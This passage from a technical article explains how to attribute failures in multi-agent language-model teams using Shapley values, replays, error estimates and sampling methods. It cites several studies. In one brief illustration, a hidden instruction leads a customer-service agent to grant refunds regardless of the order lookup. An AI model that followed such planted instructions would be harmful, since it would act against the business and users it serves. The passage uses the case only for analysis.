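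The choice of score can change the result as much as the choice of reference. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a medical team whose agents all ran on GPT-5-mini. One agent assigns each case to specialists, who discuss it over several rounds while a lead physician summarises. One reviewer stores the reasoning for later cases, and another checks the final advice for safety and ethics. The researchers replaced the model behind one role at a time with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. They measured accuracy on 100 diagnostic questions and ethical reasoning on another 200.

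The two rankings were almost the reverse of each other. Replacing the specialists' model lowered diagnostic accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement. The safety reviewer was an exception, because replacing its model lowered both accuracy (by 0.01) and the ethics score (by 0.08). The effects on accuracy are too small to support a detailed ranking, since 0.01 is one question in a hundred.

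The audit still led to a useful change. The researchers replaced the models used by the specialists, the agent that assigns cases and the reviewer that stores reasoning, which raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing diagnostic accuracy. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points, so the roles were worth keeping even though another model filled them better.

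### What to report

To interpret a share of 0.4 for the planner, readers also need to know the reference agent's model, prompt and tools, and whether its job includes checking other agents' work. They need to know the set of tasks, since a reference such as Llama3-70B can be much better than another model on one kind of task and much worse on another. They also need to know which score the developers used and what value they gave to any coalition that could not run.

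Reporting the shares under at least two references is also useful. In the two-agent team, P and C each add 0.4 to the failure rate compared with a careful planner and a coder that checks plans. If the reference coder instead follows plans as written, P adds 0.8 and C adds nothing. Averaging the two results would give P 0.6 and C 0.2, which is correct for neither reference. Separate results show that the planner falls short under both references, while the coder's share depends on whether it was supposed to check plans.

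If developers can test only one reference, it should match the change they are considering. Developers who are about to buy access to a stronger model should replay with that model, and those who want to cut costs by dropping an agent should replay without that agent.

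## What if the same team gives a different result on each run?

Suppose the developers replay the software team twice on the same task, with the original planner P, the original coder C and a reference reviewer. The program passes its tests in the first replay and fails them in the second. One replay therefore gives an unreliable estimate of v(S), so the developers have to use several runs. Any error in the resulting estimate carries over into the shares and pair scores.

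### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent choosing its next action. The agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Halving the temperature raises the probability of the order lookup to 0.869, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token.

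Hosted models often give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and that the size of the batch influences the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks.

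Willison (2025) quotes a paper that identifies the varying load on the server as the main cause of differing results, and rejects the once-common explanation that parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. The remedy is arithmetic routines that give the same result whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software with such routines, which helps developers who run models on their own servers. Customers of a hosted model have to accept whatever routines the provider uses. The problem also affects the scoring of runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) counts language model judges among the tools that wrongly rely on repeatable output.

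Other sources of randomness lie outside the model. The table adapts Hydari and Iqbal's list to the software team:

| Source | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | P happens to mention the two currencies | Fix the random seed, if the model allows it |
| Arithmetic on the server | C's next word depends on the server's load | Run the model with batch-independent routines |
| Assembly of the prompt | The software retrieves a different note from memory | Save the retrieved notes and reuse them |
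| Control software | A timeout makes C start again | Fix the rules for timeouts and retries |
| Tools | A currency website shows a new exchange rate | Replay recorded tool results |

Removing a source of randomness also changes what v(S) measures. If tools never time out in the replays, the shares describe a team that never faces a timeout. If the developers replay one coalition in the morning and another at night, a difference in server load may look like a difference between agents. They can avoid this by replaying the coalitions in random order.

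### How a few words change a whole run

C reads P's plan and R reads C's program, so a small change in the plan can affect everything that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found a clear example with a single agent at temperature zero. The agent had to add a method to part of the Django web framework. In two runs, it wrote the same first 93 tokens, but then wrote that it would "search for" the relevant code in one run and "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

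Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature, running each ten times on 500 programming tasks. Within each combination, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the point at which runs first differed (from a median of token 5 to token 56 for one model) but did not make success rates steadier.

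Individual tasks varied much more than these averages suggest. One combination solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its results were mixed on about 37% of tasks. With a stronger model, Devstral-2, results were mixed on about 27%. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) warns that two runs can have nearly the same overall success rate but different results on many tasks.

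Repeated runs help separate bad luck from a consistent fault. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs, which suggests a consistent fault.

Comparing single runs can easily mislead the developers of the software team. The original team fails at a rate of 0.90, and replacing R with the reference reviewer lowers the rate to 0.70. If the developers run each version once, both runs end the same way in 66% of comparisons, so R seems to make no difference. In 27%, only the original team fails, and R seems fully responsible. In the remaining 7%, only the team with the reference reviewer fails, as if R had prevented a failure.

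### How precise are the scores?

If the developers run a coalition K times, the variance (average squared error) of the estimated failure rate is v(1 − v)/K, where v is the true failure rate. The variance is largest when v is 0.5, where it equals 0.25/K. Its square root, the standard error, gives the typical size of the error.

In a team of three, an agent's Shapley value combines all eight failure rates. Four have a weight of 1/3 and four have a weight of 1/6, ignoring signs. If all runs are independent, the variances add up after multiplication by the squared weights:

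Var(φ) = (4 × 1/9 + 4 × 1/36) × 0.25/K = 0.139/K

A pair's interaction index also uses all eight rates, but each has a weight of 1/2:

Var(I) = 8 × 1/4 × 0.25/K = 0.5/K

The dividend of all three agents gives every rate a weight of 1, so it is less precise still.

| Score | Standard error | With K = 50 | With K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.373/√K | 0.053 | 0.037 |
| Interaction index of a pair | 0.707/√K | 0.100 | 0.071 |
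| Dividend of all three agents | 1.414/√K | 0.200 | 0.141 |

A pair score therefore needs about 3.6 times as many runs as a Shapley value for the same precision. Suppose the developers run each coalition 50 times and happen to get estimates equal to the true values. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side:

| Pair | Interaction index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
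| P and C | 0.325 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| C and R | 0.125 | −0.07 to 0.32 |
| P and R | 0.075 | −0.12 to 0.27 |

The developers can conclude that P and C do more harm together than separately. They can't tell whether either of the other pairs interacts. If the estimate for P and R stayed at 0.075, it would take about 340 runs of each coalition for the interval to exclude zero. The three-way dividend of 0.05 is far smaller than its standard error.

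These figures assume the worst case, in which every failure rate is 0.5. With the actual rates in the table for the software team, the standard errors at K = 50 are about 0.04 for the Shapley values and 0.08 for the pair scores. R's share of 0.092 is just distinguishable from zero, but the pair score for C and R still isn't. Larger teams have more pairs to test, so false positives are more likely. A team of six has 15 pairs, and even if none of them interacts, each has about a one in 20 chance of a 95% interval that excludes zero.

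*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) shows how easily noise can look like an agent's contribution. The system has four agents that help diagnose rare diseases. The first ranks the possible diagnoses, and the other three add comments without changing the ranking. Chen removed each of those three in turn and ran the system again on 624 patients. The share of patients with the correct diagnosis in first place moved by up to 2.4 percentage points, because the first agent could rank the diagnoses differently on each run. The largest change came from removing the agent that writes the summary, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the summary made the diagnosis worse.

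Chen recommends reporting how much the results vary when the unchanged system runs again. The developers of the software team could do this by using an exact copy of R as the reference for R. The copy's true share is zero, so any other result is noise. If the copy got 0.08, R's share of 0.092 would be too close to the noise to trust.

### Deciding one step again

In Causal Agent Replay, Shah uses an agent's randomness instead of only averaging it out. To test one step of a failed run, he keeps the earlier steps as recorded, has the same agent decide that step again, and continues the run from there. If the new runs fail less often, the recorded decision mattered. The method needs no reference agent because it compares the agent's decision with others the same agent might have made.

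But when an agent redoes an early step, it also redoes every later step, and those may turn out differently. Suppose a hidden instruction leads the customer-service agent to decide on a refund in 60% of runs, whatever it finds when it looks up the order. It then always carries out its decision.

| Step decided again | Failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.6 |
| Decide on the refund | 0.6 |
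| Call the refund tool | 1.0 |
| Write the confirmation | 1.0 |

The order lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, although it has no influence on the outcome. Shah's point-of-commitment rule therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. Here it selects the decision, because the agent no longer changes course afterward. The rule also found the correct step in a simulated run where Shah had made the middle of three steps decisive.

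However, the rule's answer can depend on the number of runs. Suppose the agent reverses its decision in 2% of cases when it calls the refund tool. The developers would probably miss this effect in a few dozen runs and select the decision, but in several thousand they would detect it and select the tool call, even though the decision matters far more. Setting a minimum effect size would avoid this.

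The method also can't detect a mistake that an agent makes in every run, so the developers would still need a better reference agent to find it.

For failures that need two steps, Shah estimates Shapley values from randomly chosen orders of the steps. He measures v(S) again in each order, even for coalitions he has already measured, because his confidence intervals come from the variation between orders. If the program reused stored failure rates, the intervals would keep shrinking as it tried more orders, even with no new runs to justify it. Developers can safely reuse the rates if they instead calculate the error from the number of runs behind each rate, as in the formulas above.

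In the planted two-step test described earlier, Shah's three estimates sum to 0.909, against an exact total of 0.91. The estimate for each decisive step was also close to its exact value. The match on individual steps is stronger evidence that the blame was divided correctly, because estimates can sum to the right total even when the division is wrong.

### Giving two coalitions the same luck

Comparisons become more precise if both coalitions have the same good or bad luck. Simulation researchers do this with common random numbers, which means using the same random draws in both versions. The variance of the difference between two results A and B is

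Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two results tend to be high or low together. For example, the software team fails at a rate of 0.20 when only P is an original, and at 0.25 when R is an original too. With independent runs, the variance of the difference is 0.3475/K. Suppose instead that both teams use the same random draws, and every draw that makes the first team fail also makes the second fail. The results differ in only 5% of cases, and the variance falls to 0.0475/K. The developers then need only about a seventh as many runs for the same precision.

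This is hard to achieve with language models. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model produce identical text if they start with the same prompt, use the same random numbers and perform identical arithmetic. Each token then matches, so the text that determines the next token matches too. But coalitions contain different agents, and eventually one of them writes something different.

In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example, a random number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, and the next 0.202 of the range selects escalation, so a draw of 0.65 escalates the case. If one different word in an earlier message raises the probability of the lookup to 0.66, the same draw selects the lookup. The conversations then diverge, and the same draw may determine a tool call in one run and a comma in the other. The covariance may then be close to zero, in which case the developers gain little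 precision over independent runs. Shah leaves common random numbers as a future refinement for this reason.

Some randomness is easier to share, because the developers can give every coalition the same tasks, input files and tool failures. They should link each tool failure to a particular event, such as the second call to the test server. If the failures instead come from one sequence of random numbers, a single extra call by C will shift all the later failures. Runs that share randomness are no longer independent, so the standard errors above don't apply. With many tasks, the developers can calculate each score for every task and use the variation between tasks to estimate the error.

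### What would have happened in last night's run?

Even a very precise failure rate describes only what a team tends to do. Suppose C succeeds half the time whether P writes a short plan or a long one. If P wrote a short plan last night and the run failed, we can't tell from these rates whether a long plan would have saved that run.

| How C's luck carries over | Chance that a long plan would have saved the run |
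|---|---|
| The same luck decides the result with either plan | 0 |
| Bad luck with a short plan is good luck with a long one | 1 |
| The luck with one plan is unrelated to the luck with the other | 0.5 |

All three possibilities produce the same failure rates, so the developers can't tell them apart with fresh replays, however many they run. They have to assume how C's luck would have carried over.

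*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) makes such an assumption explicit. One of its examples simulates treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, an AI recommends a treatment, and a clinician can override it. At step 10 of one failed run, the AI recommended mechanical ventilation and the clinician accepted. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

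To get this estimate, they represent every decision and every change in the patient's condition as a fixed rule with a random input, called noise. They find noise values consistent with the recorded run, then change the treatment at step 10 while keeping the noise the same. Several noise values can fit the same run, so they average the result over 100 samples of the noise.

They then divide the effect of 0.82 into two parts. In one calculation, the patient still gets the original treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the AI make the later decisions they would have made if the patient had received vasopressors. These decisions alone raise the chance of success by 0.374. The other 0.446 comes from the vasopressors' influence on the patient's condition.

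Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. For each set of agents, they calculate an agent-specific effect, which is the effect when only those agents change their later decisions and the others repeat what they did in the recorded run. The AI gets about 0.22 and the clinician about 0.16. Adding the two agents' separate effects would be unreliable, because that sum differed from the total by up to 95% across 8,728 alternative actions in 600 failed runs.

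Their assumption about luck is called noise monotonicity. It requires ranking the possible results, such as failure below success, and states that a higher noise value never leads to a lower-ranked result, whatever the circumstances. For the software team's coder, this corresponds to the first row of the table, where the luck that ruined the short plan would have ruined the long one too. The assumption is compatible with any set of failure rates, so fresh replays can't refute it. The researchers repeated the sepsis experiment with five other randomly chosen rankings and reached similar conclusions. That supports their averages more than the answer for any single patient.

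For language models, it is unclear which order to use. The sampling procedure that Hydari and Iqbal describe technically satisfies the assumption, because a higher random number always selects the same token or a later one in the model's vocabulary. But the order of the vocabulary is arbitrary, and rearranging it could change the answer about last night's run without changing any of the probabilities.

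Agent-specific effects can also miss a planner's influence on other agents. In a second experiment, a language model planner gave instructions to two simulated agents that collected and delivered objects. When the researchers made one agent pick up a different object, the planner sent that agent to a different delivery point. The planner's share was still zero, because the method treats the agent's new route as that agent's own response, even though the planner's instruction caused it. A planner like P, which affects the program only through its messages to C, would also get zero, but in the replays with reference agents P gets 0.292 because C can respond to a different plan.

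### Showing that the replay is faithful

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Researchers making such a claim should restore the run at an intermediate point, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. Alternatively, they can use a method with known error rates that others have validated against such tests. A claim without either kind of evidence would not count as verified by intervention.

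The standard also asks for a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unedited run. What has to agree depends on the claim:

- For a claim about one particular run, the restored run should reproduce the unedited one exactly when it uses the same random numbers.
- For a claim about what an agent tends to do, repeated restored runs should match live runs on a named measure, within a margin that the researchers chose in advance.

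Researchers should also show that their check can detect a mismatch, and count any attempts to restore a run that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured certificate in the earlier replay methods they examined, including those by Shah and by Ma and colleagues.

They show why one is needed with an experiment that uses a fixed program instead of a language model. They saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of the 24 when 20% failed. This happened because the saved state did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original. Comparing the copies only with one another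 would have missed the error.

Exact agreement between runs may be impossible on a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of four comparisons reproduced the earlier answer. A model on a server they controlled reproduced the earlier answer in all 34 comparisons. Four comparisons are too few to estimate a rate, and the tool failures in the main experiment never changed the final score because the program retried until it succeeded. So it is still unclear how much imperfect restoration distorts results for language-model agents.

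The software team's replays start from the user's request, so there is no intermediate state to restore. The developers can still check whether the original team fails about as often in the replays as in ordinary use. If it fails in 90% of replays but only 60% of comparable ordinary runs, the mock tools or some other part of the replay setup may be causing failures. The developers should find the cause before using the shares to decide which agent to replace.

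## How many replays are needed, and can they be avoided?

A team of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, and the developers run each of them K times, so a complete study takes 2ⁿ × K runs. For the software team that was 8 × 100 = 800. A team of ten would need 102,400 runs at the same K. Replacing only one or two agents at a time keeps the number of coalitions much lower:

| Agents | All coalitions | At most one agent replaced | At most two agents replaced |
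|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 211 |

Replays can be expensive even for small teams. Lu and colleagues studied teams of four to six agents. One pass through all the removal coalitions cost about $145 on WorkBench and $4,165 on BrowseComp-Plus, and they made three passes.

Larger teams need fewer runs of each coalition, because each Shapley value averages over more failure rates and the errors partly cancel. In the worst case, where every failure rate is 0.5, the standard error of a Shapley value with K runs per coalition is 0.373/√K for three agents and 0.108/√K for ten. Ten runs per coalition would bring the standard error for ten agents down to 0.034, but ten agents form 1,024 coalitions, so this would still take 10,240 runs.

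### Replacing one or two agents at a time

If the developers replace at most two agents at a time, they need to replay 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 coalitions. This gives them a leave-one-out score for every agent and a second difference for every pair, measured while all the other agents are originals. For the planner P and the coder C, the second difference of 0.35 is the relevant value for deciding whether to repair both, rather than the averaged index of 0.325.

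This design is limited because it measures pairs only in the failing team. If each of three agents can ruin every run on its own, all the scores are zero, although each pair has an index of −0.5.

Fewer coalitions don't always mean fewer runs, either. A single second difference has a standard error of up to 1/√K, so a standard error of 0.07 takes about 200 runs per coalition, or 11,200 runs for ten agents. The complete design averages 256 second differences for each pair and reaches the same precision with six runs per coalition, or 6,144 in total. (Both figures assume that every coalition gets the same number of runs.)

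If the developers need only shares and not pair scores, they can approximate them with fewer replays. They replace each agent in turn in the failing team, add each original agent in turn to the reference team, and average the two effects for each agent. P's share is then (0.50 + 0.10)/2 = 0.30. The shares for C and the reviewer R are 0.425 and 0.10, and all three are within 0.01 of the Shapley values. This takes 2n + 2 coalitions for n agents, or 22 for a team of ten. The average is exact if no group of three or more agents has a nonzero dividend.

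The developers can check the result by adding up the averages, which should total 0.80 here but total 0.825. In a team of six that fails only when all six are originals, each average would be 0.5 and the sum would be 3 instead of 1, so they would know not to trust the result.

### Sampling random orders

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition:

1. Shuffle the agents into a random order.
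2. Run the team with reference agents in every role and record the failure score.
3. Put the originals back one at a time in that order, running the team again after each change.
4. Assign each agent the change in the score when it joined.
5. Repeat with new random orders, and average the changes for each agent.

Each order takes four runs for the software team. If the order is C, R, P and the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, then R gets 1 and the others get 0. The developers can learn little from one order, but over many orders the averages approach 0.292 for P, 0.417 for C and 0.092 for R, so the developers never need a precise estimate of any single v(S).

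With M orders and n agents, the method takes M(n + 1) runs. If failure rates are near 0.5, the standard error is about 0.71/√M, whatever the size of the team. With 400 orders, the standard error is therefore about 0.035, and the method takes 4,400 runs for ten agents or 8,400 for twenty. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of doubling with each new one.

Tang and colleagues compared sampled and exact values in small versions of their simulations, with four agents and five time steps. They treated each of the 20 actions as a player, so the exact values required all 1,048,576 coalitions. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of shares have the same proportions. In the stock market simulation run with Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was 0.66 with 10 samples, 0.95 with 100 and 0.995 with 1,000.

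Tang and colleagues could run so many replays because every action was recorded or fixed in advance, so no language model had to choose one. Their figures also leave out the noise that live agents would add. A team whose agents write new messages in every replay would need more samples for the same accuracy, and each sample would take far more computation.

### Fitting a formula to some of the coalitions

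As mentioned earlier, fitting Faith-Shap's formula with single-agent terms only gives the Shapley values. The formula then predicts a coalition's failure rate by adding its members' shares to v(none). Apart from the all-reference and all-original teams, which the fit must match exactly, a coalition of s originals has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Developers who have measured only some of the coalitions can fit the formula to those and use the result as an estimate.

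The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on which coalitions are measured. If the software team's developers leave out {C, R}, they get poor estimates of 0.19 for P, 0.47 for C and 0.14 for R. If they leave out {P} as well, the estimates are 0.275, 0.425 and 0.10, which are much better despite using less data. The coalition {P} shows what P adds when it joins first, and {C, R} shows what P adds when it joins last. If only one of them is measured, the fit is biased toward what P adds in that position. Developers should therefore measure each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other agents.

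*SHAP-IQ* estimates pair terms by sampling coalitions. It uses the fact that an interaction index is a weighted sum of failure rates. In a team of three, the index for P and C adds half of each failure rate where P and C are both originals or both references, and subtracts half of each other rate. One replay of {P, C} therefore counts toward all three pair scores, with a plus sign for P and C and a minus sign for the other two pairs. In a team of ten, every replay updates all 45 pair scores, whereas a second difference takes four coalitions to measure one pair.

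*SHAP-IQ* measures all of the smallest and largest coalitions, which have the most influence, and uses the rest of its budget on random coalitions of intermediate size. It gives more weight to coalitions that were less likely to be drawn, and it keeps a running average and variance for every score. The variance covers only the randomly drawn coalitions. That is enough for a function that always returns the same value, but an agent team may fail in one run and succeed in the next, so developers would have to add the error from measuring the smallest and largest coalitions.

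### Reusing earlier work

A replay doesn't always have to start from the beginning. If the other agents don't know which version of an agent is on the team, the choice of version can't affect anything that happens before that agent's first action. To test a reference reviewer, the developers can keep the plan and the first program and restart the run where R begins to read.

If the software team worked in a strict sequence, with no revisions, all eight coalitions would require only two plans, four programs and eight reviews, or 14 agent turns instead of 24. For ten agents in sequence, the number of turns would fall by 80%.

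Reuse also means that several coalitions share the same random outcome. If P mentions the two currencies in 30% of its plans, a single stored plan would make it look as if P always does so or never does. The developers should generate new plans for each of the K repetitions and reuse them only within that repetition. With this reuse, as with other shared randomness, the error formulas for independent runs don't apply.

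Xia and colleagues both reused agents' outputs and skipped coalitions that cannot trade in their seven-agent trading team. A coalition can trade only if it includes the trader, at least one of the three analysts and at least one of the three outlook agents, which leaves 49 coalitions (7 × 7). The analysts read only market data, so each writes one summary. Each outlook agent needs one turn for each of the seven combinations of summaries, or 21 turns in all, and the trader needs one turn for each of the 49 coalitions. The total is 73 turns instead of 448, or 84% fewer, which is consistent with the reported reduction of over 80% in model calls.

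The method requires a workflow without loops that ends with a single agent. The software team doesn't qualify, because R can send the program back to C. Skipping coalitions also depends on removing the missing agents rather than replacing them. If reference agents took their place, all 128 coalitions could trade, so none could be skipped. Reuse alone would still reduce 896 turns to 182.

Myerson values reduce the number of replays needed by using the team's communication links. The method splits each coalition into groups whose members can reach one another and assumes that separate groups have no joint effect. In the software team, P and R exchange no messages directly, so the method would add their separate effects to the reference team's failure rate of 0.10 and predict a rate of 0.20 for {P, R}. The measured rate is 0.25, because the reference coder still turns P's plan into the program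 that R reads. Using the predicted rate, the shares would be 0.283 for P, 0.433 for C and 0.083 for R. The error is small here, but the assumption suits removing agents better than replacing them, because a replacement still passes information on.

Lu and colleagues applied this rule to the sets of agents they changed. In most teams every agent counted as linked to every other, so the rule reduced the number of coalitions to replay only in teams where all communication went through an orchestrator. When they replaced the models in PlanCraft teams of this kind, the ranking produced with the rule had a correlation of only 0.37 with the Shapley ranking. Over all four kinds of team, the rule reduced the cost of those replays by only 7%.

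Developers can also reduce the number of replays by grouping agents in advance. Owen values, which Lu and colleagues also tested, average only over orders in which the members of each group join one after another. With ten agents in five pairs, developers would need to replay 192 coalitions instead of 1,024. This method ignores orders in which agents from different pairs alternate, so it works best when each pair is a natural unit. Lu and colleagues saved no replays this way because they put the orchestrator in one group and all the other agents in a second.

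### When is leave-one-out enough?

Lu and colleagues also tested leave-one-out as a substitute for Shapley values. The two methods' rankings of agents had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers changed the agents. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The largest token saving came from WorkBench replays with GPT-OSS-120B. Those replays used many tokens at a low price, so leave-one-out reduced their cost by a factor of only about 5.

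The agreement was partly due to agents that a team cannot do without, such as the only coder able to write the program, because any sensible method puts them at one end of the ranking. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent on the team and compared the rankings of the rest, the average correlation fell by 0.113.

Redundancy caused the worst disagreement. Two agents on the WorkBench teams had the same job, handling customer records and email. Removing one made little difference because the other could take over, although each was useful on a smaller team. The correlation was 0.50 when the agents worked independently and 0.10 when they worked as peers, compared with 0.90 in teams whose agents communicated only through an orchestrator.

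Leave-one-out may still be good enough for choosing which agents to change. Lu and colleagues changed agents in the order that each method ranked them and averaged the success rate over every possible number of changes. Leave-one-out scored 0.4 percentage points lower than Shapley values on average, and 4 points lower at most. These averages slightly understate the difference because they include changing no agents and changing all of them, where the ranking has no effect. In further tests with other models, both methods ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings.

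But the saving in runs assumes that both methods run each coalition the same number of times, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Running each leave-one-out coalition K times takes K(n + 1) runs, exactly as many as sampling K random orders. If failure rates are near 0.5, both methods have a standard error of about 0.71/√K. Developers starting a new study can therefore get Shapley values with about as many runs as leave-one-out. Leave-one-out needs fewer runs if a coalition's outcome hardly varies between runs, because one run of each coalition is then enough, while sampled Shapley values still vary with the orders drawn.

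Someone who only wants to fix one particular failure needs neither method, because searching for the smallest repair that works, as Sharma does, takes even fewer replays.

### Asking a model to imagine the replay

Having a language model predict how a team would do without certain agents is much cheaper than running the team without them. For PlanCraft, predicting the results of every coalition cost Lu and colleagues about $27, compared with $705 for running them. But the predictions were often wrong and mostly too optimistic.

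Lu and colleagues tried giving the judge a detailed rubric, asking it to revise its answer, and taking a majority vote of three answers, but none of these consistently helped. In PlanCraft teams with an orchestrator, the real success rate averaged 0.11 to 0.15 over all coalitions, and the judge still overestimated it by 0.43 to 0.47 with these changes.

The judges were better at ranking coalitions. In PlanCraft teams that communicated only through an orchestrator, one judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the real results. Repeating the real replays gave correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 in tests on the same benchmark, so that judge was about as good as a second set of replays. On LiveCodeBench, judges usually predicted correctly that independent agents would fail without the coder. But on BrowseComp-Plus, when agents worked independently, the judges' rankings were nearly the reverse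 of the real ones, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.77. The real success rates there were uniformly low, while the judges predicted rates of 0.2 to 0.5.

A good ordering isn't enough to calculate shares, because shares depend on the differences between failure rates. If a judge underestimates every failure rate by 0.2, the errors cancel. But if it is right about the full team and about replacing either agent alone, and underestimates the failure rate by 0.4 when both are replaced, the second difference is too low by 0.4. That error could hide a strong interaction or create a false one.

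### Shares from a single run

Jiang and colleagues avoid replays by analysing how information moved through one completed run. Their method, Semantic Cooperative Games, starts with a rubric that assigns points to parts of the final output. A language model traces each part back through the messages, recording what the part was based on and which agent produced it. The method then works out which sets of agents were sufficient to produce each part, drops any set that contains a smaller sufficient one, and calculates Shapley values from the remaining sets.

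In one of their examples, four agents treat a patient with chest pain. A extracts the patient's details and symptoms, and B uses them to make a diagnosis and reduce the dose of a drug. C makes the same diagnosis from the original record, and D writes the prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and requires either A and B together or C alone. The prescription is worth 20 points and requires A, B and D.

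| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Prescription | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Total | 8.33 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

C could have made the diagnosis alone, so it gets most of the credit. The calculation also produces dividends for groups of agents, so it could provide pair scores without further runs.

These shares equal ordinary Shapley values only under strong assumptions. The result must depend on which agents take part and not on their order, the trace must show all the relevant information, and no message may mask the effect of another. It must also be true that no agent would have adapted to another's absence. If A had been missing, B might have read the original record itself, but the trace can't show whether B would have done so.

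Jiang and colleagues report 85.7% fewer model calls than an exhaustive calculation. This figure follows from the number of agents in the test. Three agents can form seven coalitions with at least one member. The exhaustive method scored all seven and the new method needed the equivalent of one, a reduction of 6/7. With four agents, the same calculation gives 14/15, or 93.3%.

The accuracy figures come from 50 medical questions. With three agents, the method's ranking had a correlation of 0.814 with the exhaustive ranking, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a language model that judged the contributions directly. With four agents, the method's correlation fell to 0.665. The researchers left out rubric items that the scoring model scored inconsistently. The agents worked on separate parts of the question and never influenced one another, so the researchers could score a coalition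 by combining existing answers. The test therefore provides little evidence about teams like the planner, coder and reviewer.

Other experiments did include agents that used each other's work. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the information that a statement supposedly depended on, the statement disappeared as predicted for 149 of 160 links. This is good evidence that the links the model found are real, but it doesn't show that the model found every link. They also planted errors in each agent's output and measured how far the team's score dropped. With medium or strong errors, the drops had an average rank correlation of 0.868 with the shares from the original run. In some cases, an agent that contributed little content could still make the whole team fail.

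The method is harder to use for blame, because failures often involve omissions. One rubric deducted points if the answer did not clearly oppose cannabinoid patches. None of the three agents clearly opposed them, but the method assigned the whole penalty to the one that had discussed them with some hesitation. The same could happen with the software team, because P's plan, C's program and R's review all fail to mention the two currencies, and a trace contains no link from an omission to the failure it caused.

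*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also calculates Shapley values from logs of failed runs. The method builds a graph of which agents used which outputs, and multiplies each agent's Shapley value by the improvement expected if that agent had worked normally. The main text doesn't explain how to find the failure score of a coalition that never ran, so it is unclear what these Shapley values divide. It is also unclear why the method reverses the direction of information flow in the graph to show causes. In the paper's own example, bad data from one agent harms the next, so cause and information run in the same direction.

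On the Who&When benchmark, the method identified the responsible agent in 48.5% of failures from automatically generated teams and 56.8% from hand-built ones. A language model that read the whole log scored 54.3% and 55.2%, so the method showed no clear gain. It was better at finding the decisive step, scoring 36.2% and 18.2%, while the language models scored at most 25.5% and 7.0%. Without Shapley values, its accuracy on the automatically generated teams fell by 6.4 points for agents and 11.7 for steps. If the researchers tested on only the tenth of the 184 failures that they set aside for testing, a difference of 6 points is about one case.

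### Very large populations

Some simulations contain too many agents even for random sampling. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) calculates shares for 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky in about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for sampling Shapley values on the same computer. The users are real accounts, but the method is also meant for simulated populations.

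It describes each user by three numbers, for followers, posts on a topic and replies received. A formula combines these into a single measure of, say, how much attention the topic gets. The method increases everyone's numbers together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much of the change in the measure comes from each user:

φᵢ = zᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂zᵢ (τz) dτ

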